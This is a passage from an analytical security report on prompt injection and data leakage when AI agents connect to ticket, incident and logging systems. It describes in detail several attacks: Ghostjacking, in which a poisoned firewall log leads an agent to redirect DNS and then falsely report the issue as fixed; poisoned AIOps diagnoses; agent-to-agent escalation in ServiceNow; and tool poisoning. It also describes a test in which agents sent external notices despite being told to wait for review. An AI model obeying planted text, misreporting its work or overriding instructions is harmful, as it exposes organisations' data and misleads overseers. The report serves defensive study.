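| Domain-name lookup | Software looks up a name containing the data | Whoever runs the domain's directory server | Agentforce |

Leaks through replies and public repositories are the hardest to spot. Blocking unknown websites doesn't stop them, because the data goes to a service the company already trusts.

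As Varonis points out, data can escape from an assistant that has no direct access to the internet. The user's browser is online and will load whatever the assistant displays, so an administrator who only blocks the assistant's internet access may miss this route. Varonis suggests that some of these attacks don't quite fit the lethal trifecta. But Willison's definition of external communication, the third condition, includes loading an image or offering the user a link to click, so an assistant without a browser can still meet it.

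### Built-in assistants and third-party agents

Rovo and Agentforce belong to the companies that host the data, so they aren't third-party agents, and the findings on them apply only partly to Pellworth. The Atlassian ticket attack and the GitHub and Supabase cases apply directly, because in all three an agent from another company reached the data through MCP.

Other assistants can have the same exit routes as Rovo. Any assistant that displays images from arbitrary addresses can leak data by loading one, and an outside agent that can open web pages could leak data that way too. Strangers can submit public forms and support tickets whichever company supplies the assistant. Rovo's particular flaws don't carry over, so Pellworth can't tell from its broken web-search setting whether the same setting works in Claude or Cursor. Turning Rovo off also wouldn't protect a company whose staff connect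 Claude to Jira.

Repairs carry over least to third-party agents. Salesforce controls the form, the records, the agent and the screen, so it could close the SalesBleed exit for every customer at once. With a third-party agent, the AI company controls whether the application loads images or opens web pages, while the ticket system's maker controls who can see a reply, so neither can close the other's exit. If Pellworth's assistant leaked a private incident through an image, changing the incident tool's server would not stop the leak, because the server would already have given the record to an authorised user.

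Connectors blur the line between built-in and third-party agents. Rovo, Atlassian's built-in assistant, can read from Slack, Google and Microsoft services, and it is a third-party agent to those companies' data. A company that has approved only Rovo may still have given it access to records from half a dozen other suppliers.

All of these demonstrations come from researchers, most of whom work at companies that sell protection against such attacks. The demonstrations are still good evidence that each route worked in the product tested, but they don't measure how often an attack succeeds. Pellworth could check its own exposure with an invented record. A tester would ask the assistant to put the record in a reply to a test customer, then in a web address and an image address on a site that Pellworth owns. The tester would then look for the record in the test customer's inbox and in the site's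 web and directory logs.

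## What does permission to write add?

The thefts through Jira and Supabase used the assistant's write access only to carry data out. Write access can also do harm when no data leaves the company. Pellworth's staff rely on incident records to decide whom to wake, what to tell customers and what to repair, so an assistant that can change those records can affect what staff do.

| Action | Possible harm | Can staff undo it? |
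|---|---|---|
| Close or downgrade an incident | Nobody responds, and the fault or attack continues | They can reopen it, but can't recover the lost hours |
| Change who is paged | Alerts go to the wrong person or to nobody | They can correct the schedule once they notice, but the missed alerts have gone unanswered |
| Publish a status notice | Customers read about a false outage or breach, or follow a harmful link | They can publish a correction, but some customers will have acted already |
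| Edit the timeline | Investigators work from a false account | Only if the tool keeps earlier versions |
| Start an automated repair | Software deletes data, weakens a setting or installs an attacker's program | They can restore settings and backups, but an intruder may already be inside |

PagerDuty's MCP server has tools for most of these actions. An agent with all of them can put someone else on call for a few hours, rewrite a schedule or add a rule that routes alerts to a different service. It can publish a status notice and add updates, but no listed tool can withdraw one. It can add notes to an incident but has no tool for rewriting earlier ones, which gives the timeline some protection.

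Tools that change settings can do more damage than tools that change one record. If planted text makes the assistant close an incident, only that incident goes unanswered, but if it makes the assistant add a routing rule, every later alert that matches the rule is misrouted, and Pellworth might not find out until its next serious outage. PagerDuty advises customers to make their AI application require confirmation before destructive actions, but closing an incident may not look destructive because engineers do it routinely.

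### Closing the record of an attack

Suppose an intruder is trying stolen passwords on Pellworth's booking service at 3 a.m. The monitoring software opens an incident, and the overnight agent reads the log to decide whether to wake the security team. The intruder has added a line to the log saying that the failed logins are a planned test. If the agent treats this claim as true but can only read, it makes a bad recommendation, and the incident stays open until someone sees it in the morning. If it can also write, it closes the incident without alerting anyone. The incident then disappears from the list of open ones and is counted in the monthly figures as a false alarm.

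If Pellworth closes an incident about an intruder with a false explanation, the error may go unnoticed. In many business systems, someone eventually complains about a false change, as a supplier would if an invoice disappeared, but an intruder has no reason to complain. The original log probably survives in the monitoring system, so an investigator could still reconstruct the attack, but the incident may have been the only thing that would have prompted anyone to look. An assistant that later searches past incidents for a similar alert may also find this one and repeat its false explanation.

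When an agent makes a change, the incident tool's history may name only the employee whose token the agent used. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), calls this "attribution collapse". He warns that a regulated company may lack the evidence to assess how serious the change was or settle who is responsible for it.

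### Ghostjacking

On 9 August 2026, Tenet Security presented a new attack at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. This attack, *Ghostjacking*, ends with an agent falsely reporting that it has solved a problem. Tenet's main example uses Cloudflare, which provides websites with a firewall and also manages their DNS records, which determine which servers receive a company's web visitors and email. The attack proceeds as follows:

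1. The attacker sends the company's website a request that the firewall will block. The planted text is in the field where a browser normally identifies itself.
2. The firewall blocks the request and copies that field word for word into its log.
3. An analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests.
4. The agent reads the planted text, which looks like a security scanner's report of a fault in the company's DNS records.
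5. The agent "repairs" the fault by changing the records so that they point to the attacker's server.
6. The agent tells the analyst that the matter is resolved.

The firewall works as intended throughout the attack, and the attacker needs no account with Cloudflare or the company. Once the records have changed, the attacker can receive the company's email, which may include password reset links. The company can restore the records quickly, but it can't recall messages the attacker has already received. The agent's report makes a quick repair less likely, because the analyst who asked for the review now believes the agent found and fixed a fault.

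Tenet's demonstration used Cursor with one Cloudflare connection for reading the log and another for making changes, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. The danger came from giving the same agent both connections. An administrator who checked only the log connection would have found it read-only and could have missed this danger.

In Tenet's tests, the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, on a setup that Coker says Cloudflare recommends. If Tenet made exactly ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. Even 56% is far too high for an agent that can redirect a company's email. The same model never ran a planted command as written in Shah's tests four months earlier, but those tests used different planted texts, tools and tasks.

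Tenet also had one AI session write an attack against another. Each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, and the attacking session tried again until the target complied, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. This was a laboratory test, but it suggests that an attacker with access to the same kind of agent a company uses could refine the text privately before sending it to that company.

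A variant of Tenet's earlier Sentry attack works through Datadog and also needs only an agent that can read reports and run commands. Tenet found more than 2,700 of Datadog's public reporting keys exposed. An attacker can use one to plant a false urgent alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it read the alert, ran the attacker's command and leaked cloud credentials.

Coker reports that attackers could also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools. A company that restored its DNS records but kept using the same agent might suffer a second attack even if the attackers planted no new log entry.

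### How many companies are exposed to Ghostjacking?

Press reports of the study mix test results with estimates of how many companies might be vulnerable.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | Successful attacks on Claude Code through Cloudflare's log | Tenet's tests |
| More than 2,700 | Exposed Datadog keys | Tenet's search of public websites |
| At least 48 | Organisations with a Cloudflare setup that may be vulnerable | Tenet's research into who uses the setup |
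| More than 15,000 | Organisations that might have a vulnerable arrangement | An extrapolation by Tenet |
| "Half of Fortune 500 companies" | Large companies said to be vulnerable | Use of Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%) |

Only the nine-in-ten figure comes from attacks. Tenet extrapolated the 15,000 from 73 public items about 48 companies, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл*. Antipov also says 2,700 organisations have the vulnerable Cloudflare setup, but SC Media and Coker both report 2,700 as the number of Datadog keys, and one organisation can have several.

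The claim about half of the Fortune 500 is the weakest, because a company can use Cloudflare without letting an AI agent read its firewall log or change its DNS records. The 48 organisations are a better guide to who might be at risk, and SC Media reports that they include six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, but Tenet didn't attack them. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests, with no confirmed use by criminals. In this respect the evidence is weaker than for Agentjacking, where Tenet's test code ran at more than 100 real organisations.

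### False evidence and automated repair

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested a similar attack much more systematically in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a year before Ghostjacking. *AIOps*, or AI for IT operations, is the use of AI to find and repair faults in computer systems. Some AIOps tools only suggest repairs, while others carry them out automatically, as Schneier (2025) notes in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*.

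The attacker in the study knows nothing about the company's internal systems and can only use its public website. The attacker's software explores the site, then sends faulty requests, such as requests for pages that don't exist. It puts the planted text, which offers an explanation for the errors, wherever a request has room for it. The site records the errors along with the text. In the main tests, more than 100 errors within a minute also set off an alert, which started the AI agent.

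The planted text contained a plausible cause and a matching repair, but no order to ignore earlier instructions. The researchers tried three harmful repairs: adding a software source that the attacker controls, returning a program to an older version with a known security flaw, and weakening a security setting. They tested each repair on three applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking system), with two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials.

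The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, although the paper's breakdown lists 20 failures, which would make the rate 89%. Pasquini and colleagues counted a success when the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted, whether the agent recommended it or carried it out. Another AI model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 20 trials by hand. The 90% therefore measures how often the agent chose the harmful repair, and fewer attacks would succeed where a person has to carry it out.

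The person might not catch the mistake, though. In one trial, the planted text contained a false claim that an outdated web server had caused the problem. The agent looked up the exact server version the company was running and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add true details to a false explanation.

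Disguising the attack as a diagnosis mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. In the setup where the original attack had worked best, they replaced the false diagnosis with ten familiar prompt-injection phrases, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of those trials and mostly ignored it in the rest. Detection software from Microsoft and Meta flagged none of the false diagnoses, and a third detector caught only 15%.

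Attacks on the hotel system succeeded least often, at 82%, because it recorded only web addresses, and address formatting garbled the planted text. Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. Both models are old as of December 2026, so the 90% rate is a poor estimate for current agents. But Tenet got a similar rate from a newer model with another disguised repair, which suggests that better models alone hadn't solved the problem by then.

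The attack can also work if the attacker waits for the agent to start on its own. Pasquini and colleagues ran 15 further trials in which the agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. The attack succeeded in 11 of them, even with the agent and model that had resisted it best.

### Removing outsiders' text from the logs

The same researchers built AIOpsShield, a defensive filter whose success *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises. Before the agent goes into use, the defender sends a harmless marker through every public input and searches the logs for it to find which fields an outsider can fill. The software then makes a template for each type of log entry and replaces anything that later appears in those fields with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty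 errors. Engineers can still read the original log.

None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with the filter on. They also gave an agent 12 ordinary tasks with no attack, three times each with and without the filter. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The 12 tasks in that second test covered only two faults, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. If Pellworth's booking page crashed whenever a patient's name contained an apostrophe, an agent that saw "User#12" in place of the name would struggle to find the cause. Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter can miss entries with no regular structure and fields the defender failed to find.

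The filter would probably have stopped Tenet's attack through Cloudflare, because it replaces the field that identifies the browser, though nobody has reported testing this. It suits Pellworth's server logs and some of its error reports. It can't protect the support desk, because a customer's ticket is almost entirely text written by an outsider, and the assistant has to read that text to answer the complaint.

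### Planted text passed from one agent to another

Sentry has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyses error reports. In another part of the Ghostjacking study, Tenet submitted a false error report containing a harmful fix. Seer read the report and presented the fix as its own conclusion. When Cursor queried Sentry's MCP server about the error, it received Seer's analysis and acted on it by running the attacker's program.

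Seer had rewritten the attacker's text as Sentry's own advice, so Cursor couldn't tell from the analysis that the attacker had suggested the repair. Keeping outsiders' text separate from Sentry's advice therefore wouldn't have prevented this attack.

An agent can also pass a whole task to another agent. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November on a finding by Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni about Now Assist, ServiceNow's built-in AI. Now Assist agents can call on other agents for work they can't do alone. Costello set up one agent that reads and categorises tickets and another that can read, create and update records. He then created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's.

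That user opened a ticket with planted instructions in its description. When an administrator asked the categorising agent to process the ticket, the agent lacked the tools to carry out the instructions, so it called the record-management agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to send data out by email and to give a malicious user the administrator role. Unlike the theft of a single ticket, that role could let an attacker keep returning until someone noticed and removed it.

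The recruited agent had more powerful tools, but both agents acted with the rights of the administrator who had asked the question. If a support worker with limited access had asked it, the agents couldn't have read the confidential ticket or assigned the role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello agreed that it wasn't a bug, but blamed "certain default configuration options". ServiceNow is partly right, because the attack needs tools that run without asking the user, and customers can require supervision or put agents into separate teams. But its defaults place agents on the same channel in one team and let them find each other, often without the administrator realising. Customers hardly chose a risk that was on by default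 and poorly explained, so better documentation was only part of the remedy. AppOmni (2025) had a reason to publicise the problem, because that same month it announced a product that monitors Now Assist agents. However, its account of the settings is specific enough for customers to check.

Now Assist is ServiceNow's own product, so the test didn't involve a third-party agent. But some incident tools, including incident.io's, let an outside assistant send requests to the supplier's agent through MCP. If Pellworth's administrator removed every obvious write tool but let the assistant send requests this way, planted text could still cause the assistant to send the supplier's agent a request to close an incident.

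## What can go wrong without a planted instruction?

Incident data can also leak when nobody has planted instructions in a ticket. The MCP server may have a flaw, attackers may breach the agent's vendor, or another connected server may be malicious. Sometimes an assistant with valid access posts a private record where unauthorized people can read it.

### A fault that crossed between customers

Asana, which makes software for assigning and tracking work, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to another. UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug appears to date from the first release, in which case it lasted 34 days. The exposed data could include task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025).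 There is no sign that anyone viewed another company's data or that an attacker used the bug.

A customer could have set every permission correctly and still been at risk, because the fault was in the server that was supposed to enforce those permissions. The bug exposed at most what the connected employee could see, so a customer risked less by connecting a junior employee than by connecting an administrator.

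Asana took the server offline as soon as it found the bug and restored it on 17 June, but was slower to explain the outage. In status notices copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana announced "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers. For twelve days, customers had no reason to check what their assistants had fetched, although UpGuard praises Asana's openness.

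Asana couldn't delete copies of the data in other companies' systems, such as an AI company's conversation history, so it had to ask customers to delete any that wasn't theirs.

### A server that fetches any address

Many MCP servers have a tool that fetches content from a web address, such as a page linked in a ticket. In *server-side request forgery*, someone gets the server to send a request to an address its developer never meant it to visit. A stranger on the internet can't open an administration page on Pellworth's internal network, but an MCP server inside that network may be able to. If the server fetches any address it receives, the stranger can have it fetch that page and return the contents.

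An attacker may not need an AI assistant to exploit this flaw. According to PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, an MCP server accepts requests from any program that can send them. Planted text could also trigger the flaw by making an assistant supply the address, but the server would remain open to direct requests even if the model resisted all planted text.

In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed this type of flaw: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had reported the flaw to all five.

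Google's server, which connects agents to databases, cleaned the text that callers supplied but didn't check *redirects*, replies that send a program to a different address. A request sent to a permitted system could therefore end up at an internal one. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as vulnerable and gives Google's own severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, but only one checked addresses against a list of approved sites. The other fetched any address the caller gave.

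Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no code in common would make the same mistake, and he regards the five repairs as confirmation. The mistake does recur, even at organisations with large security teams, but these cases can't be used to estimate how common it is because he chose which servers to examine. Forkast reports that BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and classed 36.7% as potentially vulnerable. Such a scan can find code that accepts an unchecked address, but the harm depends on what the server can reach from where it runs.

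MCP Atlassian is a server for Jira and Confluence, separate from the one Atlassian hosts. OSV's *CVE-2026-27826* (2026) reports that before version 0.17.0, anyone who could reach this server over a network could make it send a request to any address they chose, without signing in. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes how an attacker on the same local network could take full control of the machine with two requests by combining this flaw with another that let them write files to it. The software had more than 4 million downloads. A copy that accepted connections only from its own computer was much safer than one that a whole office could reach.

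Attackers have exploited at least one flaw in an MCP server outside the laboratory. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) reports that on 2 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an MCP flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities for the first time. The flaw was in the sign-in check of LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models. In some circumstances, LiteLLM replaced the caller's identity with an empty one and allowed a request it should have refused.

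### The theft of Drift's access tokens

The largest real breach of ticket data through an AI agent's connection happened in August 2025 and didn't involve MCP. Drift, made by Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support tickets. Attackers broke into Salesloft, stole Drift's access tokens and used them to enter customers' Salesforce accounts.

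The thefts ran from as early as 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers exported large amounts of data, including support tickets, which Salesforce calls *cases*. They then searched the data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage and analysis service. Google concluded that the attackers mainly wanted these credentials, which could let them into more valuable systems.

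Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed what happened in its own Salesforce account:

| August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The attacker logs in with Drift's stolen credential and lists the kinds of record in the account |
| 13 | The attacker studies how cases are structured and retrieves some |
| 14 | The attacker counts accounts, contacts and users, and checks how much data the interface will release |
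| 16 | The attacker counts the cases |
| 17 | The attacker exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's access to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 access tokens for its own services. It doesn't ask customers for such tokens, but people paste them into tickets while trying to get something fixed. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and found no suspicious use of them. The count doesn't include credentials for other companies' services, so Cloudflare urged customers to replace anything secret they had ever sent to its support desk.

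The attackers also took support data from PagerDuty. *Salesloft's Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data* (Parekh, 2025) reports that a few customers had included their PagerDuty keys in this data, and that the company then revoked those keys. If any of these was a general key, it could have given the attackers all of that customer's incident records. PagerDuty found no evidence that anyone had entered its own platform.

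CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* called Drift a "third-party AI agent", but Drift's AI played no part in the theft. Salesforce accepted Drift's tokens from whoever presented them, so the attackers didn't need to manipulate a model. An AI company that connects to incident systems over MCP may store the same kind of credential. A thief who obtains it can call the MCP server directly, bypassing the assistant and any approval prompt it would have shown. Binding a token to one server doesn't stop a thief from using it there, and a short lifetime helps little if the thief also has the refresh token used to obtain new ones, as Drift's attackers did.

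The attackers also reached data outside Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that they had used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in the product as stolen. Pellworth has connected one assistant to four systems, so a single breach at the AI company could give attackers access to all four.

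Separate tokens for each employee protect less against a thief than against curious colleagues, because someone who steals every stored token gets the combined access of everyone who connected the assistant. If one of Pellworth's two administrators has connected it with her normal account, the thief can access all 2,000 incidents.

### A connected server that is malicious or altered

The application gives the model the descriptions of all connected tools in one list, whoever wrote them. *Tool poisoning* is an attack in which someone who controls an MCP server hides instructions in those descriptions. The instructions are planted, but they are in the tool itself and reach the model before the assistant opens any tickets, so filtering tickets and logs doesn't remove them.

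Suppose Pellworth's engineer connects a free server that converts times between cities. Its description contains an instruction for the model to attach the latest incident to every request. When she asks what time last night's outage began in Sydney, the assistant fetches the incident with her token and sends it to the stranger who runs the server.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of tool poisoning on seven MCP clients. Five didn't check tool descriptions before passing them to the model, and MCP doesn't require clients to do so. Claude Desktop and the coding agent Cline ask the user to approve a tool call and show everything it contains, but the user has to scroll sideways to read a long entry, so stolen data can be out of view when they click "Approve".

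Six of the clients ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but gave different results, which is good evidence that the client's design matters. The researchers also claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't support that because it hardly varied the model.

A survey found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Inspecting a server before connecting it would catch some of these, but the operator can change a tool's description later, so a time converter that an administrator approved in March might be a different tool by June.

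A malicious server can also steal data without influencing the model. In September 2025, someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public code library. It looked like an MCP server from the email service Postmark, which was not involved. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the publisher had copied a legitimate project and added one line of code, which sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, but downloads don't measure the number of victims because one company's systems may download the same package many times.

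Postmark explains that the publisher built trust over 15 versions and added the hidden copy in version 1.0.16. If the dates in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) are right, this took only two days, from 15 to 17 September. The danger came more from users installing or updating the package without reading its code than from a long record of good behaviour.

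The tool did what its description promised, and the intended recipients got their emails. An approval prompt would have shown only the intended recipient, because the server added the hidden one after the user approved. If Pellworth had used the package to answer support tickets, the publisher would have received every answer. Koi Security discovered the theft and contacted the package's developer, and the package then disappeared from npm. The Stack notes that users still had to remove the copies they had installed.

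Public directories of MCP servers offer little protection. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security found no vetting by the marketplaces that listed 15,465 servers, some of them at expired domains. Anyone who buys an expired domain can run a new server at the old address and receive requests from assistants still set up to call it.

A malicious server could also exploit faults in the client. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in the official Python toolkit for MCP software that allowed a server to redirect the sign-in exchange and collect the client's credentials. The maintainers fixed it in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, but developers still had to update any client built with an older version.

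### Disclosure in ordinary use

An agent can expose private incidents even when every company and server involved is honest. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer programs for their users, distinguishes three ways this happens. The agent may include private items, such as other tickets on the same screen, because they appear next to the ones it needs. It may respond to a vague request like "send the list" by sending everything. Or it may share something with the wrong people, such as by sending the whole company a summary suited only to the security team.

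Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, measured how often agents send a tool private facts that it doesn't need. They gave nine agents 2,150 tasks, with simulated business systems that recorded every call. No attacker was present. For each task, the researchers had decided which facts each tool needed, and they calculated:

over-disclosure rate = forbidden disclosures made ÷ forbidden disclosures possible

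Suppose a dental patient's booking fails, and the assistant has to text the patient and open a ticket for Pellworth's engineers. The engineers need the booking number and the error message, but not the patient's name, phone number or medical condition. If the assistant puts the phone number and the condition in the ticket, it has made two of the three forbidden disclosures, a rate of 67%.

In the study, the overall disclosure rate was 51.43% for tickets and 34.79% for handoffs to other teams. The agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing tasks in the part of the test built around private data, so a manager who checked only whether the ticket existed and described the problem would have been satisfied. Disclosures were common in free-text fields, probably because those fields accept any text.

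The researchers didn't give the agents their rules about which tool needed which fact, so the study measures the agents' unaided judgement. A company that stated such rules might get better results, but few have written down which facts belong in a ticket. Without those rules, an assistant connected with its default settings would have to guess.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, tested the same kind of judgement in simulated office communication. Each of 125 scenarios required an agent to pass on some information while withholding other material that it found in the same search, usually four items of each kind. A second model judged what the agent had disclosed and agreed with human reviewers 83% to 91% of the time. These are the results for four of the nine models:

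| Model | Scenarios with any sensitive disclosure | Sensitive items disclosed | Necessary items passed on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least but also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Across the tests, agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to disclose more sensitive information. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.4, so a company may find a model that does fairly well on both. All these models are old by the standards of December 2026, and their percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for current models. However, GPT-5 disclosed more than the older GPT-4o, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem.

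The agents were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues, and they disclosed more to superiors than to subordinates. An incident assistant mostly writes to colleagues, so at Pellworth it may be more likely to summarise a personnel complaint for a department head who has no right to read it than to send one to a customer.

Agents can send sensitive information to outsiders by mistake. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a test, with no attacker involved, in which a user asked a team of agents to audit a queue in Freshdesk, a ticket system, for exposed personal data. The tickets included a social security number, a card number and health information. The user clearly told the agents to wait for a review of the draft before sending any notice, but they used an available tool to send three external notices anyway. Two of the notices contained findings that linked customers to the kinds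 of sensitive data in their tickets. This single example doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

### Records that stay with the supplier

Private incident details, such as the database password from Pellworth's outage, can also build up in the conversations an AI company stores. Cloudflare's old support cases were worth stealing because they still contained customers' tokens, and an AI company's stored conversations could be worth stealing for the same reason.

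The amount of data at risk grows with the storage period. If Pellworth's staff have 40 conversations a day that include incident data, an AI supplier that keeps them for 30 days holds 1,200 at any time, and one that keeps them for a year holds 14,600. Deleting a conversation from the screen may not delete it from the supplier's logs and backups, so Pellworth's contract should set a storage period for each. The contract should also cover any other company whose model the supplier rents, and state whether the supplier's staff may read conversations or use them to train models.

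The shortest retention period isn't always best. If the assistant closes the wrong incident, the conversation may be the only record of why, and an investigator might not ask for it until weeks later. Pellworth could export the conversations that led to changes and store them under its own access rules, then have the AI company delete its copies early.

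## How well do models and filters resist planted instructions?

Published success rates for planted instructions range from 0% to more than 90%. Most developers' newer models resist them better than their older ones. But much of the range comes from differences between the tests, so a rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

### How researchers measure resistance

Many tests follow the method of AgentDojo, a 2024 *benchmark* (a standard set of test tasks). Researchers give an agent an ordinary task in an imitation workplace, with tools such as email and files, and hide an instruction in something the agent will read while doing it. In a version for Pellworth, the assistant might have to summarise today's tickets, one of which contains an instruction to copy a private incident into a reply.

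The researchers then check whether the agent wrote the summary and whether it copied the incident. They need both results, because an agent that refused to open any ticket would never leak anything but would also be useless. The usual measure of resistance is the *attack success rate*:

attack success rate = attacks that achieved the planted goal ÷ attacks attempted

An attack success rate depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a tester tries 100 texts in each of ten situations, and 20 of the 1,000 tries succeed. The rate per try is 2%. The share of situations in which at least one try succeeded is 10% if all 20 successes came in the same situation, and 100% if two came in each. A developer could truthfully publish either the rate per try or the rate per situation.

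How freely the attacker can adapt matters as much. Some testers reuse a fixed list of texts that worked on older models. Others use an *adaptive attack*, designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker reads the target's earlier replies and changes its approach, while the target treats each message as new. When only the attacker's first turn counted, it succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. A test limited to that turn would have made the targets look almost immune, even though the attacker would have had no chance to use what it learned from their replies.

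### Three results for one model

Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, shows how far the choice of test can move the result.

| Test | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic's browser test | 129 scenarios in which the agent uses websites | 0% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 tries at each attack | 2.0% |
| FrontierBreach | Long office tasks, with five tries | 10.0% |

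The first two results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also reports 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, on the second test. The third comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by PromptArmor, the company that found the leak through Rovo.

No attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser test, which is impressive but doesn't justify removing "may" from the headline. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might do in a browser, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with no successes. The test also didn't cover tickets or logs.

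PromptArmor instead took attack methods its researchers had found in real products and planted them in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It advertises the attacks' high success rates against leading models as a strength of the benchmark. The 10% therefore describes resistance to attacks chosen for their strength, and most planted text in a real support queue would probably be weaker.

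A narrow definition of success can also lower the reported attack rate. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest for Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in three weeks, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an agent had leaked a private incident and then mentioned it to the user, the attack would have counted as a failure, although Pellworth would regard the leak as a breach.

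At the other extreme, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, which sells AI safety products, and that is a reason for caution. But their results and the contest's could both be right, because the two teams used different tasks, attacks and definitions of failure.

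Changing one condition at a time is a better way to learn what causes the differences. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) used this approach to test 14 models against an adaptive attacker. A tester could, for example, keep the model, the task and the planted goal the same and move the text from a web page to a ticket. Any change in the rate would then come from the move to a ticket or from chance.

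### What recent models score

Comparisons within one test are more informative. The FrontierBreach leaderboard covers 22 models, all at a medium reasoning setting. These are seven of them:

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | 0.2–4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | 1.4–7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | 3.8–11.4% |
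| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | 10.1–20.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | 42.9–57.1% |
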